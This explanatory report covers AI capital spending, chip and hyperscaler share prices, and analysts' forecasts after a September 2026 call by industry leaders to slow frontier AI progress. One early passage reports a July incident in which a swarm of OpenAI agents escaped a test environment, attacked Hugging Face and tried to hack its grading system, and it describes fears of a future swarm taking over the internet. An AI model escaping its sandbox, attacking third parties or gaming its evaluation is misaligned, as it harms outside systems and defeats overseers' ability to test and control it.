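# Why AI capital spending was expected to survive the September 2026 selloff, and what happened next

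## The September 2026 warnings and the spending plans they called into question

AI models run on specialised chips in data centres, and a handful of large technology companies pay for most of the construction. On Monday 14 September 2026, AI-related shares fell worldwide, two days after the head of Anthropic, a leading AI developer, asked the industry to slow down. Several analysts still expected spending on data centres and chips to continue, because the company leaders who called for a slowdown wanted models to improve more slowly but had not asked for less construction, and because the chips that train a model can later run it for paying customers. The more immediate danger was that spending would grow more slowly, which could hurt the firms that sell the equipment even while total spending was still rising.

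### The call to slow down

The warnings began with Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit Anthropic and explained why in a series of social media posts. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, dates the posts to four days before the essay by Anthropic's chief executive, which means Tuesday 8 September. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reported that Coxon accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. According to White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, Coxon thought things could be out of control by the end of 2027.

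On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) got out of a test environment, attacked the AI company Hugging Face and tried to hack the system that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

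The plan had three steps:

- Each company that builds frontier models, meaning the most capable models of the day, would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some of this coordination was legally difficult and would need government support.
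- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei hoped to gain "even an extra year or two" for safety research before models reached critical levels of capability. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

None of the three steps would require American companies to build fewer data centres or buy fewer chips, but two details of the plan summarised in Parekh (2026), *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, do concern computing. Amodei considered limits on training compute, the computing capacity used to build a model, but thought companies could game them too easily. He preferred checkpoints based on what a model can do. For instance, a model that could break out of common test environments would need certified safety properties before release. He also wanted to keep advanced chips and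 chipmaking equipment out of China, which is a concern for companies that sell chips but would not restrict data centre construction in America.

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) explained that Amodei also thought democracies could slow down only by the length of their lead over Chinese projects. Anyone who wants to preserve that lead has a reason to keep adding computing capacity, even if the next model is delayed. The plan would have threatened construction more directly if governments had adopted it and then chosen compute limits, an option Amodei liked less.

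Support from other developers came within hours. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised to admit independent evaluators too (reply reproduced in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Gibson reported that Altman also told staff OpenAI was considering slower development. The company had delayed its Astra model the week before to strengthen safeguards. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but thought parts of the plan needed another look.

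Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, was more reserved. White reported that he backed independent evaluators but said companies also had to "accelerate and spread the benefits of AI" and that a handful of entities should not control it. His answer arguably matters more for spending than Altman's, because Microsoft is one of the companies that pay for the data centres, and he did not sound as if he planned to build less.

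Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the leading AI chips, had taken the opposite side two days before the essay appeared, according to Parekh. During a visit to Ireland, President Trump rejected the idea as a gift to China. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) reports that on 14 September he called the premise a "sick conspiracy" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry accused the American companies of fearmongering and said China had no plans to slow down. With both governments opposed, the second and third steps were unlikely to become binding soon, leaving mostly voluntary promises.

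In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that Amodei's concern was genuine but argued that it came second to commercial ambition. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was still preparing to sell shares to the public and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf was criticising the safety plan, but the same facts suggest that spending would continue, because a company about to go public has strong reasons to keep growing, and growth takes compute.

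Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which combined proposals for legislation with voluntary steps by Anthropic. The company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and it delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, noted that the 14 days was much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wanted the law to require. A large data centre usually takes a year or more to build, so delays of this length would by themselves be little reason to change construction plans.

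### Who pays whom

Most of the companies that made the slowdown call do not pay to build the data centres they use. AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their compute from hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data-centre operators (Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and, in some counts, Oracle), and from neoclouds such as CoreWeave, younger companies that rent out AI chips and often borrow heavily to buy them. Both buy chips, memory, networking, power and cooling equipment from infrastructure suppliers, of which Nvidia is the best known. Some hyperscalers, such as Alphabet and Meta, also train frontier models in their own data centres.

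Businesses pay developers to use their models, developers pay data-centre builders for compute, and the builders spend that income, along with their other income and whatever they can borrow, on more equipment. A slowdown in models can therefore affect the builders by reducing what developers pay them. Reuters' *Analysis-Investors nervous about AI spending slowdown after industry warnings* (2026) raised the possibility that a forced pause would cast doubt on the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which were planning to sell shares. Developers that cannot raise money have less to spend on compute. This is probably the most direct way the slowdown call could have cut spending, and it depends on investors losing confidence in the developers rather than on anything in Amodei's three steps.

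Capital spending, or capex, is money a company spends on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres, chips and power equipment. The company pays for these assets when it buys them, but spreads the cost in its accounts over the years they are in use. A surge in capex therefore strains a company's cash well before it reduces reported profit.

The strain shows in free cash flow, which is the cash a company earns from its operations minus its capital spending. A company that earns $120 billion in cash and spends $100 billion on data centres has $20 billion left. If its capital spending rises by 36% the next year and it earns the same amount of cash, its free cash flow drops to minus $16 billion, and it has to borrow, sell shares or draw on its savings.

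Guidance is a company's public forecast of its spending or results, usually updated every three months. It is the best evidence outsiders have of what a company plans, but the company can revise it at any time.

### Training, inference and the reuse of chips

Training builds a model, and inference is running the finished model for users. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* divides training into two broad stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. In post-training, its developers refine it, for instance to reason better or to refuse malicious requests. The same amount of compute improves a model a good deal more with some methods than with others, so the number of chips is only a rough guide to how fast models improve.

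Much of the case for continued spending rests on the ability of the same chips to both train and run models. Training a frontier model takes a vast number of chips, which can then run many copies of the model at the same time. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* cites a 2024 estimate by Amodei of millions of copies. A company that postpones a training run can therefore use its chips to run existing models instead of leaving them idle.

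One of the stricter proposals for a slowdown relies on this. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, suggested a temporary government-ordered pause on improving frontier models. One way to enforce it would be to require companies to spend all their compute on inference, so that models would stop improving while every chip stayed in use. Orders for new chips might still fall, because capacity freed from training earns money only if customers want the extra inference. If they don't, companies that rent out compute would have more than they could rent and good reason to cut their next order.

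### How much the companies expected to spend

Bank of America's research arm estimated the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle at around $795 billion in 2026 and nearly $1.08 trillion in 2027, according to Reuters. That is an increase of about $285 billion, or 36%. More than eight months of 2026 had passed by mid-September, so the first estimate included a good deal of money already spent, while the second was entirely a projection. Both figures are the bank's estimates, not the companies' own guidance.

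Other totals from the same period can differ by large amounts even when all are correct. Some analysts leave out Oracle, and some add neoclouds. The companies also define their spending differently. Amazon's capex includes warehouses and delivery equipment, and Microsoft's headline figure includes finance leases, which are long rental contracts that accountants treat much like purchases. Microsoft's financial year ends in June and Oracle's in May, so "2026" can refer to different months. A total for whole companies, like Bank of America's, will also exceed an estimate of AI spending alone. Adding developers' rental bills to the hyperscalers' capex counts some spending twice, since part of the rent pays for the same chips. The safest way to judge change over time is to follow one estimate with the same companies and definitions throughout.

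### Three things that could slow

In September 2026, "AI is slowing down" could mean that models would improve more slowly, which is what Amodei asked for, that capital spending would grow more slowly, or that capital spending would fall below the previous year's level. These need not happen together.

Bank of America's figures show how much the last two differ. The first row below is its 2027 forecast, and the other rows are hypothetical.

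| Spending in 2027 | Change from $795 billion in 2026 | Shortfall against the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| $1,080 billion | up 36% | none |
| $900 billion | up 13% | $180 billion (17%) |
| $795 billion | no change | $285 billion (26%) |
| $700 billion | down 12% | $380 billion (35%) |

In the $900 billion case, the hyperscalers spend $105 billion more than the year before, so an analyst who predicted that the boom would continue could fairly claim to be right. But suppliers would have $180 billion less to compete for than the forecast implied. A chip maker's sales grow only if its customers buy more than they did the year before. Investors who paid for 36% growth and now expect 13% will pay less for the shares, even with orders at a record. This is one reason chip companies could see the heaviest selling on 14 September without any hyperscaler cancelling anything.

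Computing capacity would keep growing even if spending stayed flat. Capex measures what companies add each year, so another $795 billion in 2027 would buy many more chips on top of those already running. Models could keep improving on that hardware even if suppliers stopped growing. Conversely, developers could hold models back while the hyperscalers build at full speed to serve existing customers.

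A fall in share prices cannot show which of these is happening. Chuck Carlson, who runs Horizon Investment Services, told Reuters that cancelled orders and cancelled data-centre construction deals would, because they would be "something concrete" as opposed to "just talk".

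## What share prices showed

Investors had to value AI shares before they knew whether orders would be cancelled. Amodei's essay appeared on a Saturday, and the first large markets to open after it were in Asia on Monday 14 September.

### Asia

Shares in SoftBank, a Japanese group that is one of OpenAI's largest investors, were among the worst performers. They fell as much as 13% (Koopman, 2026, *Tech stocks slide as AI extinction warnings rattle markets*) and closed down 10.7% (Choe, 2026, *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier*). Kioxia, which makes memory chips, fell as much as 9.8%, but its loss had narrowed to 6% by a later report (Chan, 2026, *Asian shares are mixed and OpenAI investor SoftBank shares plunge*).

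SoftBank's share price is a poor guide to what investors thought about data centres, because the company had problems of its own. Altman had told Fortune, in an interview published on Saturday, that OpenAI would not go public that year. This meant SoftBank would have to wait longer to turn part of its stake into cash, and analysts cited in Xinhua's *Tokyo stocks end mixed as AI slowdown calls weigh* (2026) blamed the delay for the fall. *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that SoftBank was also borrowing $11.87 billion for OpenAI, more than the $10 billion it had sought. Dan Baker of the research firm Morningstar told Chan that the fall probably reflected the chance that regulators would slow AI development.

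The memory makers' shares bear more directly on the question of spending. SK Hynix was down 5.3% and Samsung Electronics 2.8% in Chan's report, and their losses pulled South Korea's Kospi index down 3.3% by the close. Taiwan's TSMC, which manufactures chips for other companies, had lost only 1.2% in early trading. Koopman noted that Samsung and SK Hynix were planning to invest more than $500 billion in a new chipmaking hub, and that Kioxia and its American partner Sandisk were putting more than $31 billion into extra supply. A company that has committed to new factories has to pay for them even if demand falls short, which probably made these shares more sensitive to the weekend's news.

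Other shares in the region did much better. Japan's Nikkei index fell about 2% in the morning but closed only 0.8% lower, and the broader Topix rose 0.7% because investors expected higher Japanese interest rates to help banks. Hong Kong and Shanghai were slightly up when Chan reported.

### New York

The Nasdaq Composite, an American index dominated by technology companies, lost 1.3% early in the day. It recovered to close down 0.6% at 26,186, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026). The broader S&P 500 fell 0.5% and the Dow Jones Industrial Average 0.3%. Choe noted that more companies in the S&P 500 rose than fell.

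The chip makers recovered much less. Nvidia closed down 3.4% and Micron, another memory maker, 5.3%. Intel lost 5.6% (刘, *综述丨人工智能股大跌拖累美国股指走低*, 2026). AMD was down between 5% and 6% in the morning and finished about 4% lower (The News International, *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown*, 2026).

The table compares prices during the day with closing prices. The middle column gives the day's low for SoftBank, an early low for the Nikkei and the Nasdaq, and a single reading taken during the day for each of the others.

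| Share or index | During trading | At the close |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | down 13% | down 10.7% |
| Nikkei | down about 2% | down 0.8% |
| Kospi | down 2.5% | down 3.3% |
| Nasdaq Composite | down 1.3% | down 0.6% |
| Nvidia | down more than 3% | down 3.4% |
| Intel | down 5% to 6% | down 5.6% |
| AMD | down 5% to 6% | down about 4% |

Shares in several software companies rose that day, including Autodesk (7.8%), Intuit (5.5%) and Adobe (5.3%). Choe explained that these shares had tumbled earlier because investors feared competition from AI products. If models improve more slowly, such companies have longer to adapt. Their gains suggest that investors took the slowdown call seriously as news about models, since it is hard to see why expensive oil or higher interest rates would have helped a maker of tax software.

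### Suppliers fell while their customers rose

The most useful evidence about spending was the split between companies that sell equipment and companies that buy it. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, reported late that morning that the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip companies, was down almost 6%. Among the buyers, Alphabet was up almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4%, but Amazon was down about 1.6%.

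The split in morning prices seems to have lasted until the close. Communication services, the S&P 500 sector that includes Alphabet and Meta, closed up 2.8% while the technology sector closed down 1.7%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). Microsoft also closed higher, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Leaders Are Calling for a Slowdown* (2026).

Gil Luria, head of technology research at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, gave Roytburg an explanation. If AI keeps improving exponentially, Microsoft, Amazon and Google have to keep building to meet demand. If progress slows, they can stop adding capacity and collect the returns on what they own. He predicted that in a real slowdown all of them would stop building and "just digest what they have", and compared this to Amazon's cutback in warehouse construction after the pandemic. He doubted that such a slowdown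 was under way.

Suppose a hyperscaler collects 100 in cash from its operations and spends 90 on data centres and chips, leaving free cash flow of 10. If it cuts that spending to 60 and still collects 100, its free cash flow quadruples to 40, but its suppliers' sales to it fall by a third. The cut is good news for the hyperscaler's shareholders and very bad news for its suppliers' shareholders.

The example assumes operating cash stays at 100. It would fall if developers had less to spend on compute, but the hyperscaler would still have more free cash than before as long as the drop was less than 30.

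However, having more cash this year does not by itself make a company more valuable, because the 30 it didn't spend would have bought equipment that earned money later. If those future earnings are worth 24 today, cancelling the purchase makes the company 6 richer. If they are worth 36, cancelling it costs the company 6. So if investors did bid up Alphabet and Microsoft because they hoped for lower spending, they must have doubted that the last part of the planned spending would pay for itself. That would matter for the prediction that spending would continue, because shareholders might then reward a company for building less.

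David Wagner, a portfolio manager at Aptus Capital Advisors, made a milder version of the argument, 刘 reported. He thought slower growth in capital spending might hurt company earnings but would probably improve free cash flow, which would give share prices some support.

The gains may have another explanation. The technology analyst Dan Ives suggested that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, Meta and other model developers could use the time to catch up. In that case, Meta's shares should rise because its competitive position improves, and it might well spend more. Luria's and Ives's accounts both predict a higher share price for Meta on 14 September, but they have opposite implications for its next chip order.

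Amazon doesn't fit Luria's account very well, since it is one of the largest builders and its shares fell that morning. The shares may have fallen because Amazon also runs a large shopping and delivery business, which suffers when fuel is expensive and households have less to spend. Neocloud shares also fell, although neoclouds buy chips rather than make them. Luria grouped CoreWeave with Nvidia as a company that sells infrastructure to others. A neocloud that has borrowed heavily to expand also has less cash left over when it stops building, because it still has to repay its lenders.

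James Humphries of Mindset Wealth Management told Reuters that shares in AI chip and infrastructure suppliers fell so readily because investors had long priced them for an uninterrupted boom in capital spending, which left almost no room for disappointment.

### Oil, bond yields and the Federal Reserve

Investors were also worried about oil that Monday. Saudi Arabia had shut down an important pipeline after an attack, and Brent crude, the international benchmark, rose to nearly $110 a barrel in the morning before settling at $105.68, up 1% on the day. It had been below $72 in early July.

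Expensive oil raises inflation, which pushes up interest rates. The yield on the 10-year US Treasury note, the return on lending to the American government for ten years, reached 5% for the first time in nearly three years. The Federal Reserve was due to announce its interest-rate decision on Wednesday, and traders put the probability of a rise at 88%, according to Xinhua.

Higher yields hurt AI companies in two ways. When investors can earn more from safe bonds, they pay less for profits expected far in the future. Borrowing also costs more, and Reuters' *AI risk warnings rattle global markets* (2026) reported that AI companies increasingly relied on debt and on circular financing, in which suppliers and customers fund one another. The 10-year yield had been 3.97% before the war with Iran began in February. An increase of one percentage point adds $1 billion a year in interest for a company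 that borrows $100 billion.

But most of that increase had happened before 14 September. The yield was 4.96% on Friday and 4.98% late on Monday. A rise of 0.02 percentage points reduces the present value of a payment due in ten years by about 0.2%, far less than Nvidia's 3.4% fall. Oil and interest rates also affect companies of every kind, yet most shares in the S&P 500 rose. Bond yields probably made investors more nervous in general, but the slowdown call better explains why they sold chip makers in particular.

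### The rest of September

The causes of Tuesday's moves are easier to tell apart. AI shares held steadier in early trading, according to WGAU's *AI stocks hold steadier as Wall Street drifts lower* (2026), but the Nasdaq Composite closed down 0.8%, a bigger loss than Monday's. The 10-year yield rose to 5.04%, its highest since 2007, and Brent closed at $108.75, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks fall as Fed begins policy meeting* (2026).

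On Wednesday the Federal Reserve raised interest rates for the first time in three years and suggested that more increases might follow (PBS News, *U.S. stocks slip after the Fed raises interest rates*, 2026). The Dow lost 631 points, or about 1.2%, roughly four times its loss on the day of the AI selloff. According to Dittman's *Dow Falls 631 Points After Fed Hikes Rates* (2026), shares had been steady until Fed chair Kevin Warsh began discussing the decision and what would come next.

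Technology shares then finished the month well. TMTPost's *美股收盘*, a Chinese summary of American trading, gave these changes:

| Index | September | July to September |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq Composite | up 1.9% | up 2.5% |
| S&P 500 | down 0.5% | up 2.0% |
| Dow Jones Industrial Average | down 4.3% | down 2.7% |

The Nasdaq Composite did best of the three indexes in September, when it should have done worst if fear of an AI slowdown had dominated the month. It almost certainly ended September above its close on the 14th, because it finished the month well above its end-of-August level, while the Nasdaq 100, which contains many of the same companies, had fallen below its own end-of-August level when it touched a six-week low on the morning of the 14th. Venema (2026), in *S&P 500, Nasdaq Outperform in Historically Tough September*, called both the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq resilient for a month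 in which shares often do badly. Interest rates were still a worry, and Culp (2026), in *Trading Day*, reported on 30 September that yields on long-dated Treasury bonds had risen for seven days in a row.

Over the quarter, Microsoft gained more than 37% and Nvidia more than 14%, while Intel lost more than 13%. These figures start in July, so they can't show how each company did after the slowdown call, but they put Monday's losses in proportion. Reuters noted that the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index was still up nearly 60% for the year after the selling. Even if the index had closed down the 6% it lost that morning, it would have lost only about a seventh of the year's gains.

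### What a fall of 3.4% can imply

A share price reflects both how likely investors think an event is and how much damage they think it would do. If we assume a level of damage, we can calculate how much the probability changed. The following example is an illustration, not an estimate of what investors believed.

Suppose a slowdown in AI spending would cut a supplier's value by 40%, and investors had thought a slowdown very unlikely. If the probability they assign to it rises by 10 percentage points, the shares should fall by 10% of 40%, or 4%. Nvidia fell 3.4%, which corresponds to a rise of about 8.5 percentage points (3.4 ÷ 0.40).

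The answer depends heavily on the assumed damage:

| Value lost in a slowdown | Rise in probability implied by a 3.4% fall |
|---|---|
| 20% | 17 points |
| 40% | 8.5 points |
| 60% | 5.7 points |
| 80% | 4.3 points |

The estimated rise in the chance of a slowdown depends more on what caused Nvidia's fall than on the chance investors started with. If investors had already put the chance at 20%, the rise in the 40% case would be 7.8 points instead of 8.5. If oil and interest rates accounted for half of Nvidia's loss, the rise would be only about 4 points.

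Other companies' share prices offer a rough check. If the probability of a slowdown rose by 8.5 points, Micron's fall of 5.3% implies that a slowdown would destroy about 62% of its value, which is high but possible for a memory maker in the middle of an expansion. SoftBank's fall of 10.7% would imply a loss of about 126%, which is impossible. Either the probability rose by more than 8.5 points or, more likely, much of SoftBank's fall came from its particular problems with OpenAI.

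The day's trading shows fairly clearly that investors thought the suppliers and the neoclouds would lose from lower capital spending, but it doesn't provide a forecast of that spending. Nvidia's 3.4% fall is consistent with a small chance that orders collapse, but also with near certainty that they will grow slightly more slowly than investors had hoped, in which case total spending could still set a record. The timing can't be inferred from the price either, so investors may have been worried about 2028 rather than the next quarter.

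Share prices can also affect spending directly, because a company whose shares have fallen raises less money from each new share it sells, and its lenders may charge more interest. A long slump could therefore have forced neoclouds and developers to cut back even if demand for compute held up. A single Monday's fall was too short to have that effect, and shares rose at Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, which pay for much of the construction.

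## What analysts predicted and why

Chris Beauchamp, chief market analyst at the trading platform IG, was one of the first to warn that the slowdown call might reduce construction. Koopman quoted him at 8:27 a.m. London time on 14 September, six hours before New York trading opened. Beauchamp said that the rush to develop AI "seems to have stopped in its tracks", which raised "the possibility of a slowdown in data centre rollout" or of weaker demand for chips. Either would undermine investors' reasons for owning many of the best-known AI shares.

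Beauchamp's second statement appeared at 12:43 the same day in *London software stocks enjoy 'boon' after calls for AI slowdown* (Koopman, 2026), a report on two companies in London's FTSE 100 index. Sage, which makes accounting software, and RELX, which sells information and analytics, had suffered from the same fear of AI competition as the American software companies. Beauchamp thought their revenue prospects would become "much brighter" if the AI giants did slow down.

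The two statements are consistent, because a real slowdown would hurt companies that supply data centres and help companies that compete with AI products. In the morning Beauchamp spoke as if the slowdown had already begun, and by lunchtime he was treating it as only a possibility. But he did not predict in either statement that spending would continue, and no other statement from September has been found in which he did. He was upbeat about the sector in December 2025, in *Tech outlook brightens as AI spending broadens and rate cuts loom*. When IG returned to the subject on 9 November, in an interview reported in EconoTimes' *Nvidia turmoil risks domino effect across AI stocks, IG says*, its warning was about share prices. The prediction that spending would survive the selloff therefore came from other analysts, mainly Dan Ives, Ashley Oerth and Erik Kratz.

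### Spending continues because nobody slows down

Gil Luria of D.A. Davidson doubted that a slowdown was under way. He told Roytburg that no AI developer had announced a moratorium on training. He also thought the companies in the race would either all agree to slow down or all keep going. If both premises are right, all the developers were still racing on 14 September, and the hyperscalers had to keep building to serve them.

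Luria's test could completely miss a slowdown that a company makes without announcing a moratorium, such as OpenAI's delay of its Astra model. The test works better for spending than for models, because a slowdown too mild to need an announcement would probably be too mild to change many orders.

The premise that no company would slow down alone had good support. According to *האזהרות מפני ה־AI מציפות את השאלה* (2026), an analysis in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, developers that slowed down could lose customers, researchers and investors. Chuck Carlson of Horizon Investment Services similarly told Reuters that once OpenAI and Anthropic had completed their planned share sales, he expected their public shareholders to demand that they "continue to grow".

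Ashley Oerth, an investment strategist at the asset manager Invesco, was also sceptical. In Analist.be's *Invesco*, a Dutch-language article published on 16 September, Oerth acknowledged that calls to restrain AI had never had such broad support among industry leaders. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had joined Huang in rejecting a pause, and neither Trump nor China wanted one. Oerth expected any pause to be temporary and had seen no concrete sign of a change of course. As far as Oerth knew, Anthropic had not changed its plan to invest $520 billion in infrastructure.

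All of these pressures act on a company that slows down alone. A law that bound every developer would remove most of these pressures, because customers and researchers could not leave for a faster rival. Luria's all-or-nothing premise therefore implies that a voluntary slowdown is unlikely, but that a compulsory one would be large.

Ives, by contrast, assumed that OpenAI and Anthropic might slow down, and suggested that Meta and other rivals could then catch up. In a post on X that Monday, he told investors to "see around the corner" and noted that China was not slowing down. Roytburg added that Z.AI, one of China's leading AI developers, had raised another $5 billion over the weekend.

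Roytburg wrote that Ives did not think spending was in danger, but Ives's remarks in the article do not mention spending. That conclusion follows from his premises only if the companies catching up would buy at least as much compute as OpenAI and Anthropic gave up, which I would not take for granted.

Following is usually cheaper than leading because a follower can copy methods the leaders have already tested, and it has less catching up to do if the leaders slow down. Meta would have a reason to spend more only if it hoped to take the lead, and Zuckerberg's refusal to consider a pause suggests that it might.

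The point about China is weaker as an argument about American data centres. Z.AI's $5 billion is about 0.6% of what Bank of America expected the five hyperscalers to spend in 2026, and money spent on computing in China does not appear in their capex. Chinese competition matters more politically, because it gives American politicians a reason not to restrain their own developers.

### Spending continues even if models improve more slowly

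Oerth also had an argument that did not depend on the developers ignoring Amodei. It runs as follows:

1. Companies keep investing in data centres as long as demand for compute keeps growing.
2. Existing advanced models are becoming cheaper through distillation, a method of training a smaller model to imitate a larger one.
3. Lower costs lead more people and businesses to use AI, which raises demand for compute.
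4. Investment can therefore continue even without a stream of more powerful models.

The third step is the doubtful one, because a model is usually cheaper as a result of needing less compute for each task. If a distilled model needs a fifth of the original's compute and customers use it three times as much, total demand for compute falls by 40%. Demand rises only if they use it more than five times as much, and at eight times it rises by 60%. Distillation also needs a stronger model to imitate, so if the best models stopped improving, this source of lower costs would eventually run out.

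Oerth could answer that demand looked healthy at the time, having cited Oracle's recent results and the rental prices of Nvidia's H100 chips. This evidence is valid but limited, because customers were renting those chips while models were improving quickly. Some of the demand came from the training race, and some from businesses that expected better models soon.

Oerth acknowledged that if developers did slow down sharply, demand for compute could fall, and investors might question whether the productivity gains they expected justified the billions spent on AI. Oerth considered a long-lasting drop in demand the greatest risk, because it could leave the industry with too many data centres and slow the whole investment cycle. AI-related companies also make up so much of the stock market that the damage could spread well beyond them.

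Oerth predicted that investment would come under real pressure only when growth in demand for compute faltered. Slower growth can reduce spending even while demand is still rising. Suppose the industry has 100 units of capacity and demand grows by 50%, so companies add 50 units. If demand grows by 30% the following year, they need 195 units in total and add only 45, which is 10% less than the year before.

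In this example, construction shrinks unless growth stays above a third. The example leaves out the replacement of old chips, changes in equipment prices and any existing shortage. A shortage would delay the drop in construction, because builders would first have to serve customers who were already waiting. Still, someone who accepts Oerth's argument should watch how fast demand is growing, not just whether it is.

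### Safety rules and the cost of finance

Erik Kratz, chief investment officer of Arena Private Wealth in Chicago, thought the slowdown call might even help construction. He told Reuters that "the buildout doesn't stop because the CEOs asked for guardrails" and that a credible safety framework would make long-term capital spending "easier to underwrite". Underwriting an investment means accepting its risk in return for a payment.

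Kratz did not spell out the steps, but the reasoning is probably that credible rules make a serious AI accident less likely, so lenders can charge less and more projects become worth building. A data centre has to earn money for many years to repay its lenders, and an accident during that time could drive customers away or lead a government to shut systems down.

Suppose, for illustration, that lenders see a 3% chance each year of an event that would destroy half the value of their loans. They would need about 1.5 percentage points of extra interest to cover that risk. If safety rules cut the chance to 1%, they would need only 0.5 points, and a company borrowing $10 billion would save about $100 million a year. That one-point reduction would roughly offset the rise in the 10-year Treasury yield between February and mid-September.

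Kratz's argument depends on lenders believing in the rules, but in mid-September these were still mostly voluntary promises. Trump's opposition reduced the chance of heavy regulation, but also the chance that the government would provide a credible framework.

Kratz said the real risk was "regulatory overreaction", not a slowdown in development, presumably meaning rules strict enough to stop companies using or selling what they had built. A lender who welcomes a safety inspection would still charge more, or refuse to lend, if a regulator could close the building without warning. Kratz did not say what separates a credible framework from an overreaction, so almost any outcome could fit his view.

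Members of Congress had ideas that might fall on either side of that line. ABC News' *How important is AI to the stock market?* (2026) mentioned a "kill switch" for rogue AI and federal standards for vetting models. Ivan Feinseth, an analyst at Tigress Financial, said such a measure could curtail some AI growth, and he also worried about borrowing costs. But he distinguished "between a concern and a catastrophe" and expected the industry to hold up. Mike Loukas, head of TrueMark Investments, called the scrutiny a test and, much like Kratz, acknowledged that leaving safety risks unaddressed could also do harm.

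ABC News also cited an estimate from the bank ING that AI investment had accounted for about a third of American economic growth in 2026. Restricting construction would put that growth at risk, which makes a severe overreaction by the government less likely, though voters might care less about growth after an accident.

Some analysts were still expressing optimism similar to Kratz's at the end of October. Ma (2026), in *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance*, quoted a Wall Street veteran who considered constraints "healthy for the durability of the AI boom". This view concerns how long the boom lasts and is compatible with lower spending in the meantime.

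### Two different forecasts

Luria and Oerth could both say in September that spending would probably continue, but they expected different responses to a real slowdown. Luria expected the hyperscalers to stop building and rely on what they had already built, while Oerth thought they could keep building as long as wider use kept demand growing.

Some invented probabilities show how a headline forecast can hide this difference. One analyst is 90% sure that developers will not slow down, and gives continued spending a 95% chance if they don't slow down but only 10% if they do. Another is 70% sure, and gives continued spending a 95% chance if developers don't slow down and 70% if they do. Both analysts would put the overall chance of continued spending at about 87%.

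| | First analyst | Second analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that developers do not slow down | 90% | 70% |
| Chance that spending continues if they do not | 95% | 95% |
| Chance that spending continues if they do | 10% | 70% |
| Overall chance that spending continues | 86.5% | 87.5% |

The two analysts' overall figures are almost the same, but if the developers then announced a binding moratorium, the first analyst's would drop to 10% and the second's to 70%. Higher spending after September would not show which analyst was right unless the developers had also slowed down, because both expected the spending if the developers kept racing.

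Luria and Ives also disagree about which developers would slow down. Ives imagined OpenAI and Anthropic slowing down while their rivals caught up, whereas Luria thought that developers would slow down together or not at all. If Luria is right, the rivals would also slow down in a slowdown, and Ives's reason for expecting continued spending would no longer apply. Oerth's argument holds either way, because businesses can use existing models more even if every developer stops improving them.

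Kratz's view is less clear. When he said that the real risk was not an actual slowdown, he may have meant that one was unlikely, which would mean he agrees with Luria, or that one would do little harm, which would put him closer to Oerth.

### What would have proved them wrong

None of these analysts gave a date or an amount. Luria, Oerth and Carlson named conditions that outsiders could check. The table's conditions for Ives and Kratz follow from their arguments, but neither analyst stated them.

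| Analyst | Prediction or warning | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Luria | Developers are not slowing down; if they did, hyperscalers would stop building | A moratorium on training, or continued building after one |
| Ives | Rivals will use any pause to catch up | Rivals also slow down, or buy too little compute to fill the gap |
| Oerth | Investment is safe while demand for compute keeps growing | Investment drops although demand is growing as fast as before |
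| Kratz | Guardrails will not stop construction and may make it easier to finance | Lenders retreat because of moderate, credible rules |
| Carlson | A slowdown becomes a problem if companies cancel orders and projects | Spending drops sharply without cancellations |

Other commentators made claims too vague to test, because they could be right whether capex grew by 5% or by 50%. Hilton and Fitzpatrick (2026) reported in *Will AI safety concerns hinder spending?* that Jessica Inskip still saw opportunities in the AI boom. Michael Bruun of Goldman Sachs Alternatives told Reuters he saw chances to invest "into the epicenter of AI", though he was unsure about regulation, geopolitics and new technology.

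Carlson's test has the advantage of not depending on what companies say, but it would detect a collapse more reliably than a gradual slowdown. A hyperscaler can spend less without cancelling any orders, by making its next order smaller or by finishing a building and waiting to fill it with chips. A single cancelled project may mean only that a company has found cheaper electricity elsewhere. Cancellations across several companies would be strong evidence of trouble, but a lack of cancellations would be weaker evidence that spending was healthy.

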